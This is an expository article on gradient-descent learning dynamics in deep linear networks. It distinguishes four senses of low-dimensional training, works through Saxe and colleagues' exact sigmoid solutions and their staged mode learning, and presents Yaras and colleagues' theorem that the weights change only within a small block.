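# Learning dynamics in deep linear networks and the neural tangent kernel: why gradient descent follows low-dimensional paths

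## What it means for training to follow a low-dimensional path

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training searches for values that make the function fit a set of examples. Parameter counts have grown quickly, from around 61,000 in LeNet-5, a 1998 network for reading documents, to around 175 billion in the 2020 language model GPT-3 (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023, *Neural networks*). The values of a network's P parameters at any moment are the coordinates of a point θ in a P-dimensional space, called weight space, and training moves that point. Theory and experiments suggest that the point often moves in far fewer than P directions. Researchers in this area study how few directions it uses, in what sense, and why.

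The multilayer perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to every entry of the result, and repeats this through L layers: f(x) = W_L σ(⋯ σ(W₂ σ(W₁x))). Removing σ gives a deep linear network, whose output is W_L⋯W₂W₁x. The product W_L⋯W₁ is called its end-to-end map. A single matrix can compute anything this network can, but the network's training is still nonlinear because its weights multiply one another. Deep linear networks are useful models because their training is nontrivial but simple enough to solve partly.

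### Gradient descent and the objects that describe it

The loss ℒ(θ) is a number that measures how badly the network fits the examples, for instance the sum of squared differences between outputs and targets. Its gradient ∇ℒ is the vector of its P partial derivatives and points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent steps the other way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇ℒ(θₜ),

where η is the learning rate. When η is very small the steps blend into a smooth motion, dθ/dt = −∇ℒ(θ), which is gradient flow. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, take this limit, as does most of the theory, because a differential equation is easier to solve than a long chain of steps. Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. The full-batch gradient uses all of them.

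Any matrix M has a singular value decomposition, M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ⋯. The vₖ are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, the uₖ are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space, and M sends vₖ to sₖuₖ. The singular values sₖ are never negative, and the number of nonzero ones is the rank of M. Keeping only the r largest terms gives the closest matrix of rank r, with a squared error equal to the sum of the squares of the omitted singular values. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2025) bases much of its survey on this classical theorem. A symmetric matrix also has perpendicular eigenvectors, each of which it multiplies by a number called the eigenvalue, which is negative if the vector's direction is reversed.

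The Hessian is the P-by-P symmetric matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The loss curves sharply along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue and has almost no curvature along one with an eigenvalue near zero. The Jacobian J is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. With N training examples and C outputs per example, it has NC rows and P columns, and each row is the gradient of one output on one example.

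### Four claims that share a name

In practice, "training is low-dimensional" means at least four different things. None of them refers to the dimension of the path itself, since every smooth path is a curve and so is one-dimensional.

**(a) The step claim** is that each step lies in a small subspace, which may turn as training goes on. Any single vector lies in some one-dimensional subspace, so the claim has content only if the subspace comes from something other than the gradient itself. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) use the span of the top k eigenvectors of the Hessian, where k is the number of classes, and measure the share of the gradient's squared length that falls in it. For comparison, one of their networks, which classifies handwritten digits, has two hidden layers of 100 units and about 90,000 parameters, so a random direction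 would put roughly one part in 9,000 of its squared length into a given ten-dimensional subspace. To test whether the subspace turns, they project later eigenvectors onto the earlier subspace and average the squared lengths of the projections. The average is 1 if the two subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

**(b) The path claim is that the whole route through weight space lies near one fixed, flat, low-dimensional subspace.** The usual evidence is principal component analysis of weights saved during training, which finds the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports a typical result: for networks that solve differential equations, two components captured 95.1 percent of the variance under one training objective and 92.2 percent under another.

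Those figures are not decisive, because a random walk also concentrates most of its variance in a few components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, applied the same analysis to a long random walk in very many dimensions whose steps have no preferred direction. The k-th component explains a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance, so the first explains about 61 percent, the first two 76 percent and the first twelve 95 percent. This happens because each position is the sum of all earlier steps, so nearby snapshots are similar and slow waves account for most of the variance. If the walk also has a steady drift, the first component captures that too. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found variances resembling those of a random walk with drift in a linear image classifier and in ResNet-50, an image network with about 25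 million parameters. A better test would be to fix the subspace using one stretch of training, then measure how far the rest of the path strays from it and whether projecting the weights back onto it preserves the loss.

**(c) Each weight matrix changes by a low-rank amount.** To test this, one subtracts the initial matrix from the current one and examines the singular values of the difference. Balzano and colleagues do this for the next-to-last layer of four kinds of network, from a deep linear network to a vision transformer. In each case, a small portion of the singular values moves while the others stay small. They show only one layer per network, and the singular values alone can be misleading, so one should also check that the network still works when only the largest singular components of the change are kept.

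**(d) The prediction claim is that the network's outputs trace a low-dimensional path.** It concerns the list of all NC outputs on the training set, or on some other fixed set of inputs, not the weights. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) cites findings that many networks with different architectures and training choices stay near a common low-dimensional surface of predictions, and it cites these separately from findings about gradients and weights. Closeness in the middle of training is more informative than closeness at the end, because successful runs all end near the correct labels.

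None of the four claims follows from another without further assumptions. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2026) gives the clearest example of the path claim holding where the matrix claim fails. Xu trained small transformers on three arithmetic tasks modulo 97, at three sizes and five strengths of weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero). Projecting the total weight change onto two to six principal components of the path was enough to recover 95 percent of the original accuracy on every task. But capturing 90 percent of the squared size of a typical matrix's change took about half of the full rank, and cutting every matrix's change to rank 64, out of 128 or 256, left accuracies ranging from 3 to 87 percent. These results are compatible because a matrix that moves in a straight line from W to W + V follows a path with one direction, even if V has full rank. Conversely,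 a matrix can change by a rank-one amount at every moment while the two vectors that make up that amount keep turning, so that its path spans many dimensions.

Xu's reconstruction shows that the directions of greatest variance carry the learned function, but not how many dimensions the training path needed. A single direction, the straight line from the initial weights to the final ones, would be enough to restore the trained network perfectly, even if the path between them had many dimensions.

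The prediction claim is independent of the path claim for a similar reason. Many settings of the weights give the same function, so the weights can move around without changing the predictions. And because outputs depend nonlinearly on the weights, a straight line in weight space can produce a strongly curved path of predictions.

### How many directions a gradient can use

One limit on the step holds for any network with differentiable outputs and needs only the chain rule. The loss depends on the parameters only through the NC outputs, so

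∇ℒ(θ) = Σᵢ Σ_c rᵢ_c ∇f_c(xᵢ; θ) = Jᵀr,

where rᵢ_c is the derivative of the loss with respect to output c on example i. For half the squared error, that is simply output minus target. The full-batch gradient is therefore a combination of at most NC Jacobian rows. Change the targets or the loss function and r changes, but the gradient stays in the span of the same rows. A network with a million parameters that trains on 100 images with ten outputs each has at most 1,000 directions open to it at any given point.

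The bound is also uninformative when NC exceeds the number of parameters. ImageNet, a standard image collection, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, so NC is over a billion, while ResNet-50 has 25 million parameters. The bound does not apply to every training method either. Weight decay adds a component along θ to each step, and optimizers such as Adam rescale each coordinate separately, which can move the step out of the span.

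Within the span, gradient descent moves much farther along some directions than others. If J has singular values σₖ with vectors uₖ and vₖ, then Jᵀr = Σₖ σₖ(uₖ·r)vₖ, so the step along vₖ is large only when both σₖ and the error's component along uₖ are large. *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2019) reports that neural-network Jacobians have a few large singular values and many small ones, and accordingly splits the space of errors into an "information space" and a "nuisance space".

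Deep linear networks also limit the gradient in a way that does not depend on the number of examples. If a network has L matrices, each d by d, it has Ld² weights, but its loss depends on them only through the d² entries of the end-to-end map. So at any given point, the gradients of all possible losses together span at most d² of the Ld² dimensions. *The geometry of the deep linear network* (Menon, 2024) calls this property "thin gradients".

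All of this concerns one point in weight space, but in linear regression it also confines the path. The outputs are Xw, so the Jacobian is the data matrix X, which never changes. Balzano and colleagues write out the updates and show that every step adds a linear combination of the rows of X, so w always equals its starting value plus some such combination. With n examples and more than n parameters, the whole path stays in a flat region of dimension n.

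For a network with more than one layer, the rows depend on θ, and that argument fails. The smallest case is a network with two weights, a and b, one example with input 1, and output ab. Here NC = 1, so the only available direction at each point is the row (b, a). Let the target be 2 and start at a = 1, b = 0. The row is then (0, 1), and at first only b moves. As b grows, the row turns, and a starts to move too. Gradient flow carries the pair along a hyperbola to roughly (1.60, 1.25), where the row has turned by about 38 degrees. The path curves even though only one direction is available at each point. With more parameters, the same turning can, over many steps, take a path through far more than NC dimensions. For the path to stay low-dimensional, the rows must either hardly change or change in a restricted way.

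### The path is not the solution set

The solution set, the collection of all parameter settings that reach the minimum loss, is usually enormous. To fit N examples exactly, the network must satisfy NC equations in P unknowns, and each equation normally removes one dimension. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) shows that for networks with smooth nonlinearities and one output, after at most an arbitrarily small change to the data, the settings with zero loss form a smooth surface of dimension P − N, if there are any. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) gives the dimension for several outputs as P − NC. This dimension and the gradient bound add up to P because, where the Jacobian rows at a solution are independent, they span exactly the directions at right angles to the solution set.

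For a deep linear network, we can count the dimensions of the solution set by hand. Suppose the product of L d-by-d matrices must equal an invertible matrix Φ. Every factor must then be invertible. We can choose W₁ to W_{L−1} freely among invertible matrices, and the last factor must then be W_L = Φ(W_{L−1}⋯W₁)⁻¹, so the solution set has dimension (L−1)d². With L = 3 and d = 30, that is 1,800 of 2,700 dimensions. The general count agrees, because 30 independent inputs with 30 outputs each impose 900 equations, leaving 1,800 dimensions. *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size* (2026) reaches the key step by another route, showing that at any solution a change in W₁ alone can move the product in every direction.

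The set can be disconnected. In this example, a theorem in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (2019) implies that it has four separate parts, one for each combination of signs of the determinants of W₁ and W₂. If Φ is not invertible, the set is no longer smooth everywhere. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, compute its dimension for targets of any rank. Their simplest example is two numbers whose product must be zero, where the solutions are the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin.

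Training can reach a solution set of 1,800 dimensions along an almost straight path or after a long detour through hundreds of dimensions. Either path ends at one point of the set, so the set's dimension doesn't determine which route training takes.

People often confuse the two because of a well-known 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues. They trained networks inside a random low-dimensional slice of weight space and recorded how large the slice had to be before training succeeded, a number they named the intrinsic dimension. Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, define it as the smallest dimension at which a random slice meets the solution set with probability one. When the solution set is flat, the intrinsic dimension is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the solution set. In their example, D parameters must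 sum to 1. The solutions fill D − 1 dimensions and almost any line through the origin hits them, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. Success in a random slice therefore shows that solutions are plentiful, but it is no evidence of where unrestricted training would go. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) also distinguishes training restricted to a subspace from unrestricted training whose updates concentrate in one.

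### Two accounts of the path

Two theories offer explanations for why training follows a low-dimensional path. In Saxe and colleagues' theory, a deep linear network learns the modes of its data one after another, starting with the strongest. A mode is a matched pair of input and output directions in the singular value decomposition of the correlation between inputs and targets. The other theory uses the neural tangent kernel, the matrix of inner products between rows of the Jacobian. In a very wide network with suitable scaling, these rows hardly change during training, so the network behaves almost like the linear regression above.

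The accounts differ on whether the Jacobian, and with it the network's hidden-layer features, changes during training. They also differ on what determines the order and pace of learning, and on how much depends on the size of the initial weights. Experiments are needed to determine which account better describes the networks that people actually train.

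## Exact solutions for learning in deep linear networks

The smallest deep linear network has two weight matrices. W₁ turns an input x into the activities of a layer of hidden units, W₂ turns those activities into the output W₂W₁x, and the loss is half the squared error summed over the training pairs (x, y). The data affect the gradient of this loss only through two matrices: the input correlation C_xx, which is the sum of xxᵀ over the examples, and the input-output correlation C_yx, which is the sum of yxᵀ. Saxe and colleagues start from the gradient flow equations

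dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C_yx − W₂W₁C_xx)

dW₂/dt = (C_yx − W₂W₁C_xx)W₁ᵀ

where one unit of time t is 1/η steps of gradient descent. The bracket is the part of the correlation that the network does not yet reproduce. In each equation the other layer's matrix multiplies it, so each layer's speed depends on the size of the other, and if both matrices are zero nothing moves at all. Written out, the right-hand sides contain products of three weights, which makes the equations hard to solve from an arbitrary start.

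### Saddles but no bad minima

Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, had already found every point where this motion can stop because the gradient is zero. Their network has n inputs, n outputs and p hidden units, with p ≤ n. At each of these points, the end-to-end map is the ordinary least-squares solution followed by a projection onto some of the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the correlations. Keeping the p eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues gives the global minimum. Every other choice gives a saddle, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. So the loss surface isn't convex, but it has no local minimum worse than the global one. The proof needs C_xx to be invertible and the eigenvalues to be distinct, which holds with probability one for random data.

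Saddles can still slow training. Baldi, in *Linear Learning*, adds that saddles with lower loss are harder to leave because fewer directions lead down from them. Adding layers makes the problem worse. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that linear networks of any depth and width have no bad local minima, as Baldi and Hornik had expected, but also that deeper networks have saddles where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. The simplest example is a chain of three weights with loss ½(s − a₁a₂a₃)². At the origin, its first and second derivatives are all zero, so only the third-order term leads downhill.

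### Changing to the modes of the data

To find the path between these points, Saxe and colleagues assume whitened inputs. Whitening, a common step in data preparation, linearly transforms the inputs so that C_xx becomes the identity matrix. C_yx then contains everything about the data that affects training. Mode k of C_yx has input direction vₖ, output direction uₖ and strength sₖ, the singular value.

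The next step is to describe the weights by what they do to these directions. Let pₖ = W₁vₖ, the hidden activity that the input direction vₖ produces, and let qₖ = W₂ᵀuₖ, which lists how strongly each hidden unit drives the output direction uₖ. Both are vectors with one entry per hidden unit. The dot product qⱼ·pₖ is the amount of output direction uⱼ in the network's response to vₖ. A perfect network would have qₖ·pₖ = sₖ for every k and qⱼ·pₖ = 0 whenever j and k differ. Up to a constant, the loss is the sum of the squared shortfalls from that ideal:

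ℒ = ½ Σₖ (sₖ − pₖ·qₖ)² + ½ Σ_{j≠k} (pⱼ·qₖ)²

and gradient flow becomes

dpₖ/dt = (sₖ − pₖ·qₖ) qₖ − Σ_{j≠k} (pₖ·qⱼ) qⱼ

dqₖ/dt = (sₖ − pₖ·qₖ) pₖ − Σ_{j≠k} (qₖ·pⱼ) pⱼ

Saxe and colleagues call the leading term in each equation cooperative. While pₖ·qₖ is below sₖ, it adds a multiple of qₖ to pₖ and a multiple of pₖ to qₖ, so the two vectors grow longer and turn toward each other. The sums are competitive. They push pₖ away from qⱼ whenever the two overlap, because an overlap means that one mode's input produces another mode's output. The competitive terms make the system hard to solve because they make every mode affect every other.

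### Weights that stay decoupled

Suppose the weights start as pₖ = aₖrₖ and qₖ = bₖrₖ, where aₖ and bₖ are scalars and r₁, r₂, … are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of hidden units, one for each mode. Then pₖ·qⱼ = 0 for any two different modes, so the competitive terms vanish. The remaining terms in dpₖ/dt and dqₖ/dt point along rₖ, so pₖ and qₖ can change in length but never leave their line. The overlaps therefore stay zero, and so do the competitive terms. Weights of this form are an invariant manifold, a set that gradient flow never leaves once it starts there.

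For a given choice of the rₖ, this manifold is flat, with two dimensions per mode. A network with 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and ten outputs, sized for the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, has 794,000 weights. C_yx has only ten rows, so there are at most ten modes, and from a decoupled start the entire training path lies in a flat region of at most 20 dimensions. This is an exact form of the claim that gradient descent follows low-dimensional paths, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of hidden units or images. The arbitrary choice of the rₖ determines which dimensions these are. The end-to-end map, Σₖ aₖbₖuₖvₖᵀ, doesn't contain the rₖ, so two networks can move through different regions of weight space while making the same predictions at every moment.

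If the network has fewer hidden units than the data have modes, there are too few perpendicular directions for each mode to have its own. In the stable outcome, the strongest modes occupy the available directions. The saddles that Baldi and Hornik found are the cases in which weaker modes take some of those directions instead.

### One mode at a time

Each mode now obeys two equations in two unknowns:

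da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab).

Multiplying the equation for a by a and the equation for b by b gives equal right-hand sides. So a² and b² change at the same rate, and a² − b² stays constant. This follows from a symmetry of the loss, which depends only on the product ab. Doubling a and halving b, for example, leaves both the product and the loss unchanged. The two-weight network described earlier, with target 2, started at (1, 0), so it moved along the hyperbola a² − b² = 1.

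The same law holds for whole matrices. W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ stays constant under gradient flow from any starting weights, whether or not the inputs are white. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) calls the equivalent quantity in its notation the imbalance matrix. If the starting weights are tiny, the imbalance is also tiny and stays so as the weights grow. The two layers therefore end up with almost equal strengths, which justifies studying the case a = b.

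An earlier exact solution also requires balanced starting weights, though they may point in any direction. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) credits it to Fukumizu, who solved the two-matrix equations in 1998. The decoupled solution allows unbalanced weights and extends to more than two matrices, but its starting weights must point along the data's modes.

The strength with which the network expresses a mode is u = ab. The two equations give du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u), which for a = b becomes

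du/dt = 2u(s − u).

This is the logistic equation, familiar from models of population growth with limited food. The ratio u/(s − u), learned strength over missing strength, grows by a factor of e^{2st} in time t. Solving for u gives

u(t) = s e^{2st} / (e^{2st} − 1 + s/u₀),

a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, that rises from the starting value u₀ to s. The mode is half learned at

t = (1/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1).

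Because s stands in front of the logarithm, a mode with twice the strength takes roughly half as long. (If one layer starts so much larger than the other that a² + b² hardly changes, u approaches s exponentially instead, at a rate that barely depends on s.)

Suppose the data have three modes, with strengths 4, 1 and 0.25, and each starts at u₀ = 0.001. The last column below is for a network with a single weight matrix, for comparison. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derives the curve s(1 − e^{−t}) for such a network when training starts from zero.

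| Mode strength | Time when half learned | Time to rise from 10 to 90 percent | Learned strength at t = 2 | Learned strength at t = 2, single matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.55 | 4.00 | 3.46 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 2.20 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 11.0 | 8.79 | 0.003 | 0.22 |

At time 2, the two-matrix network has learned the strongest mode and very little of the others. Its end-to-end map is nearly rank one, with the strongest mode accounting for more than 99.9 percent of the map's squared size. By time 6, the strengths are about 4.00, 0.99 and 0.02, and the map is close to rank two. The single-matrix network learns all the modes at the same rate, reaching 86 percent of each by time 2, so its map has rank three throughout, with the modes in their final proportions. Both networks can represent the same functions and are trained on the same data. The two-matrix network learns the modes in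 sequence because its map is a product of two matrices, and a mode that is still weak in both layers has a weak gradient.

The loss falls in steps, from about 8.5 to 0.53 and then to 0.03, before it approaches zero. The plateaus occur near Baldi and Hornik's saddles. With whitened inputs and three hidden units, the gradient vanishes when the network has some subset of the three modes at full strength and the rest at zero, which gives eight possible end-to-end maps, seven of them belonging to saddles. Training begins near the saddle with no modes, then passes near the one with only the strongest mode and the one with the two strongest, and never goes near the other four. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* describes this saddle-to-saddle motion as typical of aligned starts near zero. Each plateau is longer than the last because the strongest missing mode sets the speed of escape, and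 that mode is weaker each time.

How cleanly the stages separate depends on u₀. Lowering it to one millionth moves the half-learning times to 1.90, 6.91 and 24.9 but doesn't change how long each rise takes. The delay before each rise therefore makes up more of the total learning time, and the transitions look sharper. Raising u₀ to 0.1 changes the order in which the modes are learned. The weakest mode then starts at 40 percent of its final strength and is half learned at 0.81, before the mode of strength 1, which is half learned at 1.10.

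The exact solution only partly supports the idea that training is low-dimensional. The path is low-dimensional while the network has learned only a few modes, but a full run uses every mode in the data. If C_yx had a thousand modes of similar strength, the network would learn them at about the same time, and the path would spread over a thousand dimensions. How low-dimensional the path is therefore depends on how quickly the singular values of C_yx fall off.

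### More than two matrices

With L weight matrices, a decoupled start requires the output directions of each matrix to match the input directions of the next, so that a mode passes through the whole stack without mixing with others. A mode then has L numbers a₁, …, a_L, and gradient flow descends the loss ½(s − a₁a₂⋯a_L)². The difference aᵢ² − aⱼ² stays constant for every pair of layers. If all the numbers start equal, the product u obeys

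du/dt = L u^{2−2/L} (s − u),

which for L = 2 is the logistic equation again. Extra layers lengthen the wait and sharpen the rise. For a mode of strength 1 that starts at 0.001, the initial speed is 0.002 with two matrices and 0.0003 with three, but halfway up, three matrices are faster, at 0.60 against 0.50. For many layers the exponent approaches 2, and the wait grows in proportion to 1/u₀, where with two matrices it grew only with the logarithm.

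The factor L alone would make an infinitely deep network learn instantly, but the loss surface also becomes steeper with depth, so the largest stable learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/L. Saxe and colleagues combine these effects and predict that an infinitely deep network needs only finitely many more steps than a shallow one, though the number of extra steps grows as the starting strength shrinks.

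Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli tested the predicted effect of depth on learning speed by training fifteen linear networks on MNIST, with 3 to 100 layers including the input and output. Each hidden layer had 1,000 units, and the initial weights were decoupled, with an initial mode strength of u₀ = 0.001. They trained the networks by full-batch gradient descent on 50,000 images, trying twenty learning rates at each depth and keeping the fastest. As predicted, the number of steps needed to reach a fixed training error leveled off with depth, and the best learning rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. These results support the formula's predictions about speed, but the initial weights were chosen to satisfy the theory's assumptions, and the experiment didn't examine the order in which the network learned the modes.

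When Saxe and colleagues drew each weight from a random distribution scaled to preserve the size of the gradient on average, learning time kept growing with depth. It did not keep growing when they used random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. A product of many ordinary random matrices shrinks almost every direction to nearly nothing and stretches a few enormously. Most modes therefore start out extremely weak and, by the equation for u, take longer to learn.

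### Starting from random weights

Decoupled initializations are unusual because constructing one requires knowing the singular vectors of the data. The solution therefore describes real training only if ordinary small initial weights move toward the decoupled manifold on their own, and the equations for pₖ and qₖ indicate that they do.

While all the weights are tiny, products of three of them are negligible, and the equations reduce to dpₖ/dt = sₖqₖ and dqₖ/dt = sₖpₖ. The sum pₖ + qₖ grows as e^{sₖt} and the difference pₖ − qₖ shrinks as e^{−sₖt}. So even if pₖ and qₖ start in unrelated directions, they become parallel and equal in length before either is large enough to affect the loss. Different modes may still overlap in the hidden layer, but once the network has learned the strongest mode, that mode's competitive term removes the other modes' overlap with it. The part of a weaker mode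 k that lies along r₁ changes at the rate sₖ − s₁, which is negative, so it decays while the rest of that mode keeps growing.

Martin and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer networks with whitened inputs, in the limit where the input, hidden and output dimensions are all large. W₂ starts at zero, and W₁ starts as a random matrix with perpendicular rows, scaled by √(2ρ). As ρ approaches zero, training separates into two phases. First, the directions of the end-to-end map align with those of the data in a time that doesn't depend on ρ, while the loss stays at its initial value. The loss falls later, on a time scale proportional to ln(1/ρ). At time c·ln(1/ρ), the network has recovered the modes with strength above 1/(2c), if it has enough hidden units for them. The half-learning formula gives the same threshold when u₀ is of order ρ. In simulations with 500 inputs, 375 hidden units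 and 500 outputs, both phases followed the predicted curves more closely as ρ decreased. The proof covers a structured start with one layer at zero, not every small random start, but it removes the need to know the data's modes in advance.

Saxe and colleagues had made the same comparison by simulation in 2013. Their data contained 32 perpendicular input patterns, each with 1,000 features generated by a branching process. Each feature's value passes down a five-level binary tree and flips with probability 0.1 at each branch, so patterns close together on the tree share most of their features. They trained a linear network with 32 hidden units from small random weights and plotted seven of its modes against the sigmoid formula. The curves had the predicted shape and order. Learning from random weights lagged somewhat behind the formula, which they attribute to the competition that the formula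 leaves out. This network has 33,024 weights, and the manifold it would have to travel near has 64 dimensions.

They trained a third network on the same data, this one with hidden units that apply tanh, an S-shaped nonlinearity. To compare it with the formula, they computed the correlation between its inputs and its current outputs and measured the strength of each data mode in that correlation. These curves were also close to the sigmoids. Some of the agreement is expected, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a tanh network with tiny weights starts out nearly linear. The comparison also tracks only the strengths of the data's own modes and omits anything else the network may have learned. Saxe and colleagues warn that the similarity is "likely to be problem dependent" and that their solutions should become less accurate as the units enter their nonlinear range.

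### Broad distinctions before fine ones

The branching data in that experiment came from research on how children acquire concepts. Children generally tell animals from plants before they tell birds from fish, and their concepts stay stable for long periods, then reorganize rapidly. Saxe and colleagues' 2018 work on semantic development shows that a two-matrix linear network follows both patterns. The network's input names an item, and its target lists the item's properties. They calculate the singular value decomposition for data from a branching tree and find that the modes follow the branches, with larger singular values for splits nearer the root. Under the sigmoid solution, modes with larger singular values are learned sooner, so the network learns the broadest distinctions first and the finest last. A single-matrix network given the same data learns all the distinctions together.

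For example, suppose four of their items (canary, salmon, oak and rose) have seven properties: one shared by all four, one shared by the animals, one shared by the plants, and one unique to each item. The singular values of this table of items and properties are about 2.65 for what all the items have in common, 1.73 for animals versus plants, and 1 each for canary versus salmon and oak versus rose. Broader distinctions have larger singular values because more entries of the table vary together along them.

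Learning in this order produces temporary errors. One example is the network's prediction of whether a salmon can fly, which should be zero because only the canary can. In the trained network, the shared mode contributes ¼ to this prediction, the animal-plant mode another ¼, and the canary-salmon mode −½. If training starts from very small weights, these contributions arrive one after another, so the prediction climbs to ¼, then to ½, and returns to zero only when the network learns to distinguish the two animals. Saxe and colleagues call these errors illusory correlations and compare them to children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones. They prove that a single-matrix network never produces them, because each of its predictions moves steadily toward the correct value.

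The network learns strong modes first. A category's breadth affects when it is learned only by making its mode stronger, and the 2018 paper includes data for which the finer categories have the larger singular values. This happens when items in neighboring categories are negatively related, so that having one category's properties makes the other's less likely than average. The paper also says that the phenomena a linear network can capture "barely scratch the surface" of human cognition, and it lists context-dependent judgment and causal reasoning among those beyond such a network.

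### What the solution assumes

Whitening is the assumption that real data most plainly violate. Saxe and colleagues relax it for inputs whose correlation matrix has the input directions vₖ as eigenvectors. For a balanced mode whose input direction has eigenvalue d, the equation becomes du/dt = 2u(s − d·u). The strength s still sets how fast the mode takes off, but u now levels out at s/d. They found that MNIST approximately satisfies this condition. For general inputs, the modes interact and the scalar equations no longer hold exactly. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) extend the method to some networks with nonlinear units. They also assume that the correlation matrices share their directions and that the weights align with them, and they consider the assumption about the weights stricter.

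The squared error is essential because its gradient is linear in the network's output, so learning depends on the data only through C_xx and C_yx. With the cross-entropy loss common in classification, the error on each example depends on the output through an exponential, so no fixed pair of matrices can replace the examples.

The learning rate η must also be small. At the solution, the steepest curvature belonging to a balanced mode in a two-matrix network is 2s, so gradient descent is stable there only if η is below 1/s, which is 0.25 for the strongest mode in the three-mode example. At η = 0.1, the half-learning times are roughly 10, 35 and 110 steps. Training takes longer when the modes vary widely in strength, because the strongest mode limits the learning rate and the weakest determines how long training lasts.

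The starting weights must be either decoupled or small, and most later work has kept the assumption that they are small. In their survey of the field, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) find the same tendency to learn a task a few components at a time across many analyses of linear networks. They report that smaller initial weights, greater depth, noisier gradient estimates and weight decay all strengthen this tendency.

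## Why the weights of a deep linear network change in only a few directions

Decoupled initial weights keep a linear network's path in a flat region with two dimensions per mode, but choosing them requires the singular vectors of the data. Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* that the path also stays in a small flat region when the initial weights are chosen without using the data. Their theorem covers gradient descent with steps of finite size, with or without weight decay, and gives the form of every weight matrix at every step.

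### The block that learns

The theorem is for the squared error and makes four assumptions. The inputs are white, so C_xx is the identity. All L weight matrices are d by d. Each of them starts as ε times an orthogonal matrix, so at first it only rotates or reflects its input and scales it by ε. Finally, the input-output correlation C_yx has a rank r smaller than d/2. With white inputs, C_yx is also the end-to-end map that the network should learn, so call it the target Φ. Then there are fixed orthogonal matrices U_l and V_l such that, at every step t,

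W_l(t) = U_l [ B_l(t), 0 ; 0, ρ(t)I ] V_lᵀ

where the semicolon separates two rows of blocks. B_l is a 2r-by-2r matrix that starts as ε times the identity. The other block is a single number ρ, the same in every layer, times the identity matrix of size d − 2r. The blocks also line up between layers, because V_{l+1} = U_l. Only B_l and ρ change during training.

Yaras and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three 30-by-30 matrices and a target of rank 3. Gradient descent updates all 900 entries of each matrix, but 36 numbers in a 6-by-6 block and the scalar ρ determine every change. The network has 2,700 weights, and its path lies in a flat region of 3 × 36 + 1 = 109 dimensions. The set of all weights that produce the target has at least 1,800 dimensions.

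Here the whole path lies exactly in one low-dimensional subspace, but the change in each matrix is only approximately low-rank. When ρ changes, so do 24 singular values of each matrix, so the difference between the current and initial matrix can have full rank even though ρ adds only one dimension to the path.

### Why the blocks never mix

The gradient with respect to W_l is

(W_L⋯W_{l+1})ᵀ (W_L⋯W₁ − Φ) (W_{l−1}⋯W₁)ᵀ.

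Suppose the target sends an input direction v to zero (Φv = 0), and the initial network sends v to an output direction perpendicular to every output of the target. Because each layer starts as a scaled rotation, the first layer sends v to ε times a unit vector h₁, the second sends h₁ to ε times a unit vector h₂, and so on. The transposed matrices send each unit vector back to ε times the previous one.

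Now apply the gradient of W_l to h_{l−1}. The factor on the right carries h_{l−1} back to a multiple of v. The target contributes nothing, because Φv = 0, and the network's own map carries v forward to the output. The factor on the left then brings the result back to a multiple of h_l. After the update, W_l therefore still sends h_{l−1} to a multiple of h_l, and only the multiple has changed. The same argument for the transposed matrices uses the condition on the output direction, and it shows that W_l sends nothing else to h_l. Both properties hold again after the step, so they hold forever. The multiple follows

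ρ(t+1) = ρ(t)(1 − ηλ − ηρ(t)^{2(L−1)}),

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. On these directions the correct output is zero, and the network is slowly unlearning its arbitrary initial response. With three matrices, ε = 0.001 and no weight decay, a step shrinks ρ by only η parts in a trillion. With weight decay, ρ falls steadily toward zero, which leaves matrices of rank at most 2r.

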